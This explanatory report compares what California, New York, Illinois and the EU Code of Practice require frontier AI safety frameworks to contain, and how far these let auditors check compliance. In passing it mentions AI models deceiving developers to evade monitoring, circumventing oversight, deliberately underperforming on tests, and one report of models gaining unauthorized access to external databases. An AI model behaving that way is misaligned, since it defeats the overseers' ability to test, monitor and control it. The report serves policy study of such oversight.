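# Minimum legal contents for frontier AI safety frameworks, and whether they give auditors an adequate standard

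## Background: how voluntary safety frameworks became a legal duty

A safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from that model. The developer names the dangers it tests for (help with making a biological weapon is the usual example), the test results that would concern it, and how it would respond to them. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California has since made a framework compulsory for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will do the same. In the European Union, most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice that commits them to writing a framework.

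In all four places, the developer still writes its own framework. Lawmakers supply a list of topics, or in Europe a longer set of requirements, and the developer decides much of what to say about each one. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its framework is therefore checking it against commitments the developer wrote. The usefulness of that check depends on what the rules require the framework to contain.

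Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. For example, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help from it.

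A company making such a commitment has to choose the "tripwire" capability, devise a test for it, and decide which safeguards are sufficient. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the conditional form spares harmless models from difficult and expensive precautions. The paper also shows why choosing safeguards is hard. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) may be able to undo that training. A commitment that covers refusals but not the security of the weights therefore leaves a large gap. In a voluntary framework, nobody outside the company has to agree with any of these choices.

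### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. They also promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that broke these promises, or published a framework with little substance, faced no legal penalty.

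California's legislature tried to go further that summer. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, adopt safety protocols before training began, and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to lead a working group on the question.

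The group published its answer in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It took no position on any particular bill and proposed principles under the motto "trust but verify". The group argued that policy should draw on companies' expertise because they know most about their own models. But the industry had not settled on norms for transparency, and the group found "systemic opacity in key areas". It therefore recommended that companies publish information about their systems, with two conditions that bear directly on audit. Policymakers should develop clear standards for what companies publish, and outsiders should have robust ways to verify companies' safety claims. The group drew both lessons from the history of consumer products and energy regulation.

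Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, took up the recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to codify the promises that leading developers had already made and to put those developers on an equal footing. SB 53 did not include the annual audit that SB 1047 would have required. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026.

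The legislature explained its reasons in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). It found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Lawmakers concluded that the public needed reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The act does more to make reporting mandatory than to make it standardized or objective. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten listed topics. The duty to comply turns a company's promises into legal obligations, but each company decides what to promise, and the act sets no level of risk that a framework has to achieve. The legislators seem to have known this, since their last finding is that collective safety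 will depend in part on developers taking due care.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the arrangement as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which regulating early may lock in rules that do not work but waiting leaves society exposed. Under SB 53, companies disclose evidence that later policy can build on, and public bodies check their claims. Some of the group also worked on the California Report, so the paper is best read as a defence of the policy by people who helped shape it. Even they say California must still decide how detailed a framework should be when it implements the act. The American Enterprise Institute, which is further removed from the policy, similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

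Europe introduced its framework requirement slightly earlier and by a different route. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. Thirteen independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, drafted a Code of Practice to show how providers can meet their duties under the act. The European Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains the requirement to write a framework, concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

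Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by adhering to it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), this gives the company a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and mitigate systemic risk. California's law, by contrast, centres on the framework itself and imposes no general duty to reduce risk.

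New York nearly adopted a stricter law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendments, which replaced the original article with text very close to California's and removed the prohibition.

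That was a loss of some importance for audit. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to it with some force, but it was a standard set outside the company, and an auditor could have judged a framework against it. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), offers a partial substitute. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. Californian legislators, by contrast, removed a power for the Attorney General to revise their act's key definitions by regulation during drafting, and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature once a year.

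Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law, Illinois SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its framework provisions follow California's almost word for word, but it also restores the audit requirement that California had dropped. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Lawyers describe the combined effect of the three statutes differently. Levi and colleagues speak of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The second description better fits the contents of the framework, because a document that satisfies one state should come close to satisfying the others. The laws are a patchwork in their deadlines for reporting incidents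 (15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two), and in their rules on supervision and audit.

### Scope, dates and supervisors

| Regime | Who must have a framework | When duties begin | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 training operations, with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
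| EU, AI Act and Code | Signatories whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones | AI Office of the European Commission |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues for penalties |
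| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 for filing a disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |

Under the state laws, a model is a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer is a "large frontier developer" if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish a basic report when it releases the model, but little else about how it manages risk. California's legislators knowingly accepted this gap, writing in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant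 catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A framework can satisfy a state law without covering any other harm.

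The European threshold is ten times lower and works as a presumption. Under the AI Act's classification rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider may therefore owe duties in Europe for a model that falls outside all three state laws.

As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties to have a framework are in operation. For the first year after August 2025, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain how they assess and mitigate risk and officials press them to improve. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to start with these dialogues, although it can now demand access to models and impose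 fines.

### What an audit is, and who writes the criteria

In an audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence about something another party is responsible for, compares the evidence with a standard, called the audit criteria, and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. Assurance is the confidence those people can justifiably place in the conclusion. The quality of the criteria limits how much assurance an audit can provide.

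In a financial audit, management prepares the company's accounts, and the auditor checks them against accounting rules set by a separate body. An investor who reads two clean audit reports knows that both companies had to follow the same rules, and that neither could relax them in a bad year.

A developer that writes its own safety framework acts as management and also sets many of the rules it will be audited against. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will test every new model for a month before release, but once gives them only three weeks. Another promises "appropriate testing". An auditor who compares each company with its own framework will report a failure at the first and may well find nothing to report at the second, although the first tested far more. Readers of the two reports could easily trust the wrong company. Lawyers drafting the next year's frameworks will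 also notice that vague commitments are safer for the company.

Lawmakers did have little to replace the companies' own criteria with. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and without one, a statutory test for dangerous capabilities might have been wrong from the start or soon out of date. That is a good reason to let developers write the first criteria, but it does not make a promise of "appropriate testing" any easier to audit.

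The easiest question an auditor might have to answer is whether the framework covers what the law lists. California's list, for example, includes the security of unreleased model weights, so an auditor looks for a passage that describes how the company protects them. A competent reader can answer this question just by comparing the framework with the statute.

Adherence is harder to audit because the auditor must check whether the developer does what its framework says, and published documents will rarely be enough. If the framework promises a month of testing by outside biologists before each release, the auditor needs the contracts, the dates on which the testers had access, and the record of who approved the release. The wording of the promise also matters, since an auditor can verify that testing lasted a month but can only argue about whether it was "appropriate". The audits in Illinois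 will assess compliance with the act's framework section, which covers both presence and adherence.

The last question is whether the framework is adequate, meaning that risk would stay acceptably low if the developer did everything it promised. Suppose the biologists had their full month but tested only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, while a thief who stole the weights could remove the refusals. The framework would contain a passage on testing and the company would have followed it, but the tests would show little about what the stolen model could do. To judge the framework inadequate, an auditor needs a view on how much testing is enough and how much risk is acceptable, and neither can come from the framework itself.

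## What California requires a framework to cover

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten elements, which are listed in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code (quoted here from AGORA's copy of the act). The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The term "catastrophic risks" limits all ten elements to a narrow set of harms.

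### Which harms count

Besides a harm of a certain size, the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The act does not quantify either phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass poisoning counts.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, a framework need not cover the risk that a model will encourage hundreds of users to harm themselves over several years. It also need not cover detailed help with conventional explosives, which are not among the listed weapons. If criminals direct a model step by step through a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage, their oversight arguably takes the harm outside the definition, although the legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a concern in its findings. The definition does not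 list discrimination, mass surveillance or political manipulation.

The act excludes three categories of risk. One is the risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can rely on this exclusion if its model repeats a published recipe, but not if the only other source is a competitor's foundation model. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from scattered research papers into a working protocol that hasn't itself been published, because lawyers could argue either way about whether the protocol is "substantially similar" to the published facts.

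Another exclusion covers lawful federal government activity, so a framework need not address lawful military operations that use the model. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Separately, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so if a model set off a stock market crash, shareholders' losses would not count toward the $1 billion figure.

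A developer can choose to cover any of these harms, but an auditor checking legal compliance would have no reason to object if it left them all out.

### The ten elements

First, a developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. The act names no standards, so the developer chooses which ones to use and how closely to follow them. It could adopt a general standard on risk management and leave out a more demanding one on testing without giving a reason.

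The developer must describe how it defines the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. It decides which capabilities to track, how many thresholds to have, where to set them and what tests to run. It may not have to publish the thresholds themselves, since it can describe how it sets them without disclosing them. Legislative staff seem to have assumed that it must. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final vote, lists the disclosure of capability thresholds among the bill's safeguards. But parts of the analysis still describe earlier drafts, including a power for the Attorney General that the final act lacks, so it is weak evidence of what the act means.

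The developer must describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its threshold assessments, so a list of safeguards with no connection to those assessments would not be enough. The developer chooses the safeguards and decides how strong they need to be. They must "address the potential for catastrophic risks", which is a weaker requirement than reducing those risks to a stated level.

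The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. "Adequacy" is the closest the list comes to a standard, but the developer judges what is adequate. The act defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. It does not define "extensively", so one company could apply the word to a model that a few researchers use all day, while another could wait until most of its staff had access. The act also does not require a developer to hold back a model whose mitigations it finds inadequate, although the companies promised in Seoul to hold back such models.

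The element on third parties requires the developer to describe how it approaches using them to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The developer chooses the evaluators and decides how much time and access they get. The act contains no test of independence, so a consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer could qualify.

The element on updating requires a developer to describe how it revisits its framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The developer must also describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, the document that accompanies a new or substantially modified model. It therefore writes the working test for when it must publish a new report. If it counted only a new training run from scratch as a substantial modification, it could spend months on further training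 that greatly improved a model's hacking skills and release the result without a new report, unless the Attorney General successfully challenged the test.

The framework must describe practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders. The act lets the developer decide how capable an attacker those practices should be able to stop, although defending against a foreign intelligence service costs much more than defending against a criminal gang. A framework could also omit intruders who only run the model on the company's servers, because they neither modify nor transfer the weights.

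The developer must also describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It chooses how to monitor for them, who responds, and whether the response includes shutting down the model. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
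- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so the developer can leave it out of this part of the framework. The act's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that also covers thefts resulting in property damage or loss. Singer and colleagues report that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such an intrusion would qualify as a critical safety incident under the framework provisions only if it also caused one of the listed injuries or catastrophic harms, or involved the specified deception of the developer.

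Internal governance is the most open-ended element. The developer must describe its practices for ensuring that it carries out the rest of the framework. It can give that responsibility to a board committee with power to stop a release, or to a manager who reports to the head of the product being released. The act does not require a named officer or a separation between the people who build a model and those who judge its risks.

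Finally, a developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. A company may use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or never release it, so rules that apply only at release would miss this risk. The developer decides which internal uses to assess, how often to assess them, and what oversight a model should be unable to circumvent.

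### From "specific detail" to "approaches"

The verb "approaches" entered the bill late, in amendments of 5 September 2025. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a news organisation's record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier text required a "safety and security protocol that describes in specific detail" matters including the developer's testing procedures. The amendments replaced the protocol with a framework describing how the developer "approaches" each topic. The change was large enough for the bill to return to committee. CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan saying that the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill since the committee heard it in July.

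The earlier wording would have required a developer to describe its tests in enough detail for readers to know what they involved. A developer can now describe an approach in much more general terms.

But neither version set a safety standard. The privacy committee of the California State Assembly had called the July bill "light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. A later analysis by the California Legislature repeated most of that passage but changed the description to "extremely light-touch". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies presented this modesty as an advantage, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers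 weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

When legislators remove words from a bill, courts often infer that they did not want the final law to have that effect. On that reasoning, the Attorney General could not insist on "specific detail". But the inference is weaker here because the amendments rewrote much of the bill instead of removing that phrase alone. The final act still defines a framework as documented protocols, and a protocol ordinarily contains steps that someone can follow. Developers must also comply with their frameworks, a duty that would make little sense if a framework could consist entirely of general aspirations. Finally, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings include standardized reporting among its aims.

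Most plausibly, a developer must describe some real procedure for each element but can choose how general the description is. Singer and colleagues leave the level of detail to be worked out during implementation. However, the act gives no state agency the power to settle it by regulation, so a binding answer would probably have to come from a court or new legislation.

### Thin and demanding answers

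The sentences below show how much two frameworks could differ on three of the elements. The thin versions are about as short as a developer could defend. The demanding versions use invented figures to show what detail is possible.

| Element | Thin version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "Our safety team uses expert judgement to set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and evaluates each new frontier model against them." | "A model crosses our biological threshold if novices using it, with its refusals removed, complete a set of laboratory planning tasks at twice the rate of novices using only internet search. At least 100 people take part in each trial. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches a doubling, we treat the threshold as crossed." |
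| Mitigations | "Where an evaluation indicates a potential for catastrophic risk, we apply mitigations that we consider proportionate." | "We do not release a model above the biological threshold until ten specialists, with 40 hours each, have failed to obtain a complete answer to any of 50 dangerous test questions. No employee can copy the weights alone. If a released model later fails the test, we withdraw it within 72 hours." |
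| Third parties | "We engage external experts to assess risks and mitigations where we consider it useful." | "Before each release, an organisation with no financial interest in our company spends at least four weeks repeating the biological trial and the test of safeguards. It publishes its conclusions without our approval. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, we treat the threshold as crossed." |

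A developer could argue that each thin sentence describes an approach, because it mentions the required activity and gives some basis for the company's decisions. This argument is weakest for the sentence on thresholds. The act refers to both "defining and assessing" thresholds, and "expert judgement" explains little about how the company does either. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that a reader learns only that the company has thresholds, which the act already assumes.

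An auditor could check little against the thin sentences. The auditor could tell from company records whether the safety team had set thresholds and compared each model with them, but could establish that the company had broken its promise on mitigations only if it had applied none, or had applied mitigations that its own staff considered disproportionate. Under the demanding version, the auditor could count the participants in the trial, recalculate the confidence interval, and compare the date of a failed test with the date the company withdrew the model.

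The demanding version could still be inadequate, even with its extra detail. Success at planning laboratory work may not predict success at doing it, and a doubling may be too high a threshold for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. But a biologist who thought so could identify the mistake and argue for a different number. With the thin version, critics would first have to find out what the company's thresholds were. A developer could also keep the demanding figures in an internal manual and publish only the thin sentences. Because the duty to comply applies to the framework, it would then arguably not cover those figures.

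### Would "We do not use third parties" comply?

The act gives some support to the view that a developer could comply by writing that it uses no outside experts, since an approach to using them can include deciding not to. The separate transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be zero. The California Senate Rules Committee explained that developers' documents must state "whether and how" they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which suggests that a negative answer is possible. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030. Legislators dropped that duty, so they are unlikely to have meant to create a similar one through a list of topics for frameworks to cover.

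However, the act's wording suggests that stating "We do not use third parties" is not enough. The act requires a developer to describe "how" it approaches "using third parties", and a company that uses none has no such use to describe. Where legislators wanted to make part of an element optional, they said so. Thresholds "may include" several tiers, and a developer must describe "any criteria" that trigger updates, which allows for there being none. The element on third parties has no similar qualification. If "We do not use third parties" complies, then so should "We do not apply mitigations" and "We do not secure our model weights", and a document made up of such statements could hardly count as protocols to manage catastrophic risk.

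The reference to the "extent" of third-party involvement is compatible with this stricter reading, because a developer could have a general procedure for using outside evaluators and still report that it did not need them for a particular model. "Whether and how" is also only a phrase in a staff analysis, and it referred to assessing and mitigating risk in general.

The arguments against the bare sentence are somewhat stronger, mainly because the permissive reading would make the other elements meaningless too. But ruling it out would do little for the public. The developer could add that it will consult outsiders whenever its own staff lack the necessary expertise, and then conclude each year that its staff have it. That would describe an approach to using third parties, and nothing in the list prevents the developer from setting a condition so narrow that it never applies.

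### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators copied California's ten elements but changed the words that introduce them. In the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, a framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following". Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the act, publicly described its requirements in nearly the same words, according to Global Relay, a compliance news service. New York also copied California's exclusions from catastrophic risk, so its law requires a more detailed account of the same limited set of harms.

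The thin sentences would be much harder to defend in New York. "Expert judgement" may describe an approach to setting thresholds, but does not describe in detail how a company handles them. The addition of "in detail" matters more than the change from "approaches" to "handles", although "handles" suggests things the company does, while "approaches" could refer to an attitude or intention. A company that used no third parties would at least have to explain itself at some length.

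New York's new AI office could also use its rulemaking power to define "in detail". It could presumably specify that a description of thresholds must include the thresholds themselves and the tests that go with them. It would find it harder to set a maximum level of risk, because the act requires developers to describe how they handle risk, and the office's additional powers concern reporting and publication.

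Illinois used California's wording rather than New York's more demanding wording. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the same ten elements, with the same exclusions. New York's wording was available to copy, since its amendments became law more than three months before the Illinois governor signed the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that New York's act was one of the models for the Illinois law.

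As a result, Illinois requires an audit but demands less detail in the framework than New York, which has no audit requirement. Developers may partly close this gap themselves, because a company that wants a single framework for all three states will have to write one that satisfies New York. When audits begin in Illinois, that company's auditor would then have a more detailed document to work with than Illinois law requires.

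## What the EU Code requires a framework to contain

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Unlike the three state laws, the Act does not define a safety framework or require companies to write one.

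*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments. In the first, signatories commit to adopting a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how they ensure that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable.

### Legal status and signatories

A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, which is a European technical standard made at the Commission's request. The act presumes that a provider meeting a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers, but it does not presume this of a provider that follows the Code. The Code's drafters wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's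 effect when it describes the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity".

The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, so such a finding would be awkward for the Commission.

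The EU AI Act's *Article 56* describes what a code should contain, including "key performance indicators as appropriate", which might have given auditors figures to check. The drafters left these indicators out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. They warned stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final version, and it contains none.

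A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It may not need a document called a framework, but the Code is likely to influence what officials expect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, so this is an informed reading rather than official policy.

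As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list did not include Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Not every company on the list of signatories needs a framework. The list includes smaller firms such as Pleias and Fastweb, and does not show which signatories have models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither has nor plans such a model can choose whether to sign the safety and security chapter.

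### The contents of the framework

Measure 1.1 requires a "high-level description" of the processes and measures that a signatory uses, or plans to use, to follow the rest of the chapter. That alone would be no stricter than California's "approaches" wording, but the processes must also satisfy the Code's other measures, many of which set their own requirements. The framework must also contain several more specific items.

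Signatories must run light tests, such as automated question sets, throughout a model's life, including before release. The framework must state the trigger points for these tests and justify them. A company could tie the tests to dates, to the amount of computation used in training, or to when more people gain access to the model. If it tested only after each fourfold increase in training computation, it would have to explain why a dangerous ability was unlikely to appear unnoticed between tests. SB 53 does not require testing at any particular stage of development.

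The framework must describe and justify the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These include thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". For each tier, the framework must outline the safeguards the company would need once a model reached it. This makes the if-then commitments of the voluntary frameworks a requirement. The outline can again be high-level. A company might write that it would add stronger filters for biological content without stating what share of dangerous requests the filters must stop.

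Unlike California law, the Code also requires a signatory to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Officials can use the forecast to ask whether the next safeguards will be ready in time. The forecast is also one of the few statements in a framework that later events can show to be wrong. If a company expected to reach the next tier in two years and reached it in five months, an auditor would have good reason to doubt its other judgements about what its models can do.

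The framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model. This wording plainly allows a signatory to answer that outsiders have no influence, while California's list leaves it unclear whether a company can give a negative answer about third parties. The Code covers independent testing of the model in a separate requirement.

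The framework must also show who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can comply by having a board committee handle oversight, executives such as the head of research manage the risks that their own work creates, and another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitor that work. SB 53 does not require companies to separate these roles.

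Even this relatively detailed part of the Code has needed explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) supplies a checklist for dividing the four responsibilities, because companies needed more clarification on this than on any other part of the commitment on responsibility.

Finally, the framework must describe how the company will update it and approve new versions internally. The company must approve its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

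### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 normally requires a signatory's acceptance criteria to define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. These tiers must be based on what a model can do, but may also use other information, such as a model's tendency to deceive people or an estimate of the likely harm.

The tiers must be measurable, which rules out a tier that begins when a model "could be dangerous in the wrong hands." A tier that begins when a model doubles novices' success on laboratory planning tasks, like the earlier hypothetical biological threshold for California, would meet this requirement even if it was set too high.

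At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a company whose model had reached the top tier would have no commitments for a more capable version. A signatory can replace tiers with other criteria if tiers do not suit a particular risk, but not for the four risks the Code specifies.

The signatory must then describe how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk from the model, and justify how this "ensures" that both are acceptable. Judging overall risk matters when a model falls just short of several tiers, such as those for biology, hacking and manipulation. The signatory would have to explain why the combination was acceptable, not just report that the model was below each tier.

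A justification, which California does not require, gives an auditor more to check than a description does. If a company argues that its biological tier is safe because written instructions cannot replace laboratory experience, the auditor can ask a microbiologist whether that is true and look for trials in which novices did the physical work with a model's help.

When a signatory applies its criteria, it must add a safety margin. The Code names three kinds of uncertainty that the margin must take into account:

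- the sources of risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after testing;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not draw out everything the model could do;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because users find ways around them.

The Code does not state how large the margin should be, except that it must be "appropriate" for the risk.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This covers training and internal use as well as release, so a company could not let even its own researchers use a model with unacceptable risks.

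If the company finds that a risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, it must add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market. California's act contains no equivalent rule.

The condition still depends on the company's own determination. An auditor could establish that the company made this determination, followed its own criteria, and did not release the model beforehand. Showing that the risk was acceptable would be much harder. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations argue that the most demanding European obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their evaluation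 results.

CSET sees the main protection as the requirement that a signatory fix its criteria in advance, so that it cannot adjust its tolerance for risk when a release is imminent. The rule does make that harder, but a signatory can still revise its framework. The Code does not forbid a revision that raises a tier, although the signatory must record what it changed and why, and must still justify the new criteria.

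### Standards set outside the company

The Code limits a signatory's choices most clearly by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. Appendix 1.4 lists them as:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

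Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this list includes manipulation, covers help with hacking regardless of human supervision, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider examples such as harm to mental health, discrimination and threats to democratic processes, but they decide for themselves which are systemic risks of their model.

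The Code also requires a full evaluation to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself) and external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere). Other researchers must be able to reproduce the evaluation. The glossary's examples of good practice include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating tests under different conditions.

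Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against a model deliberately performing badly. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. California's act contains none of these requirements.

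Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. An evaluator is independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer would fail this test, though California's list would allow it. It is less clear how much paid work an evaluator can do for the developer before becoming financially dependent. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

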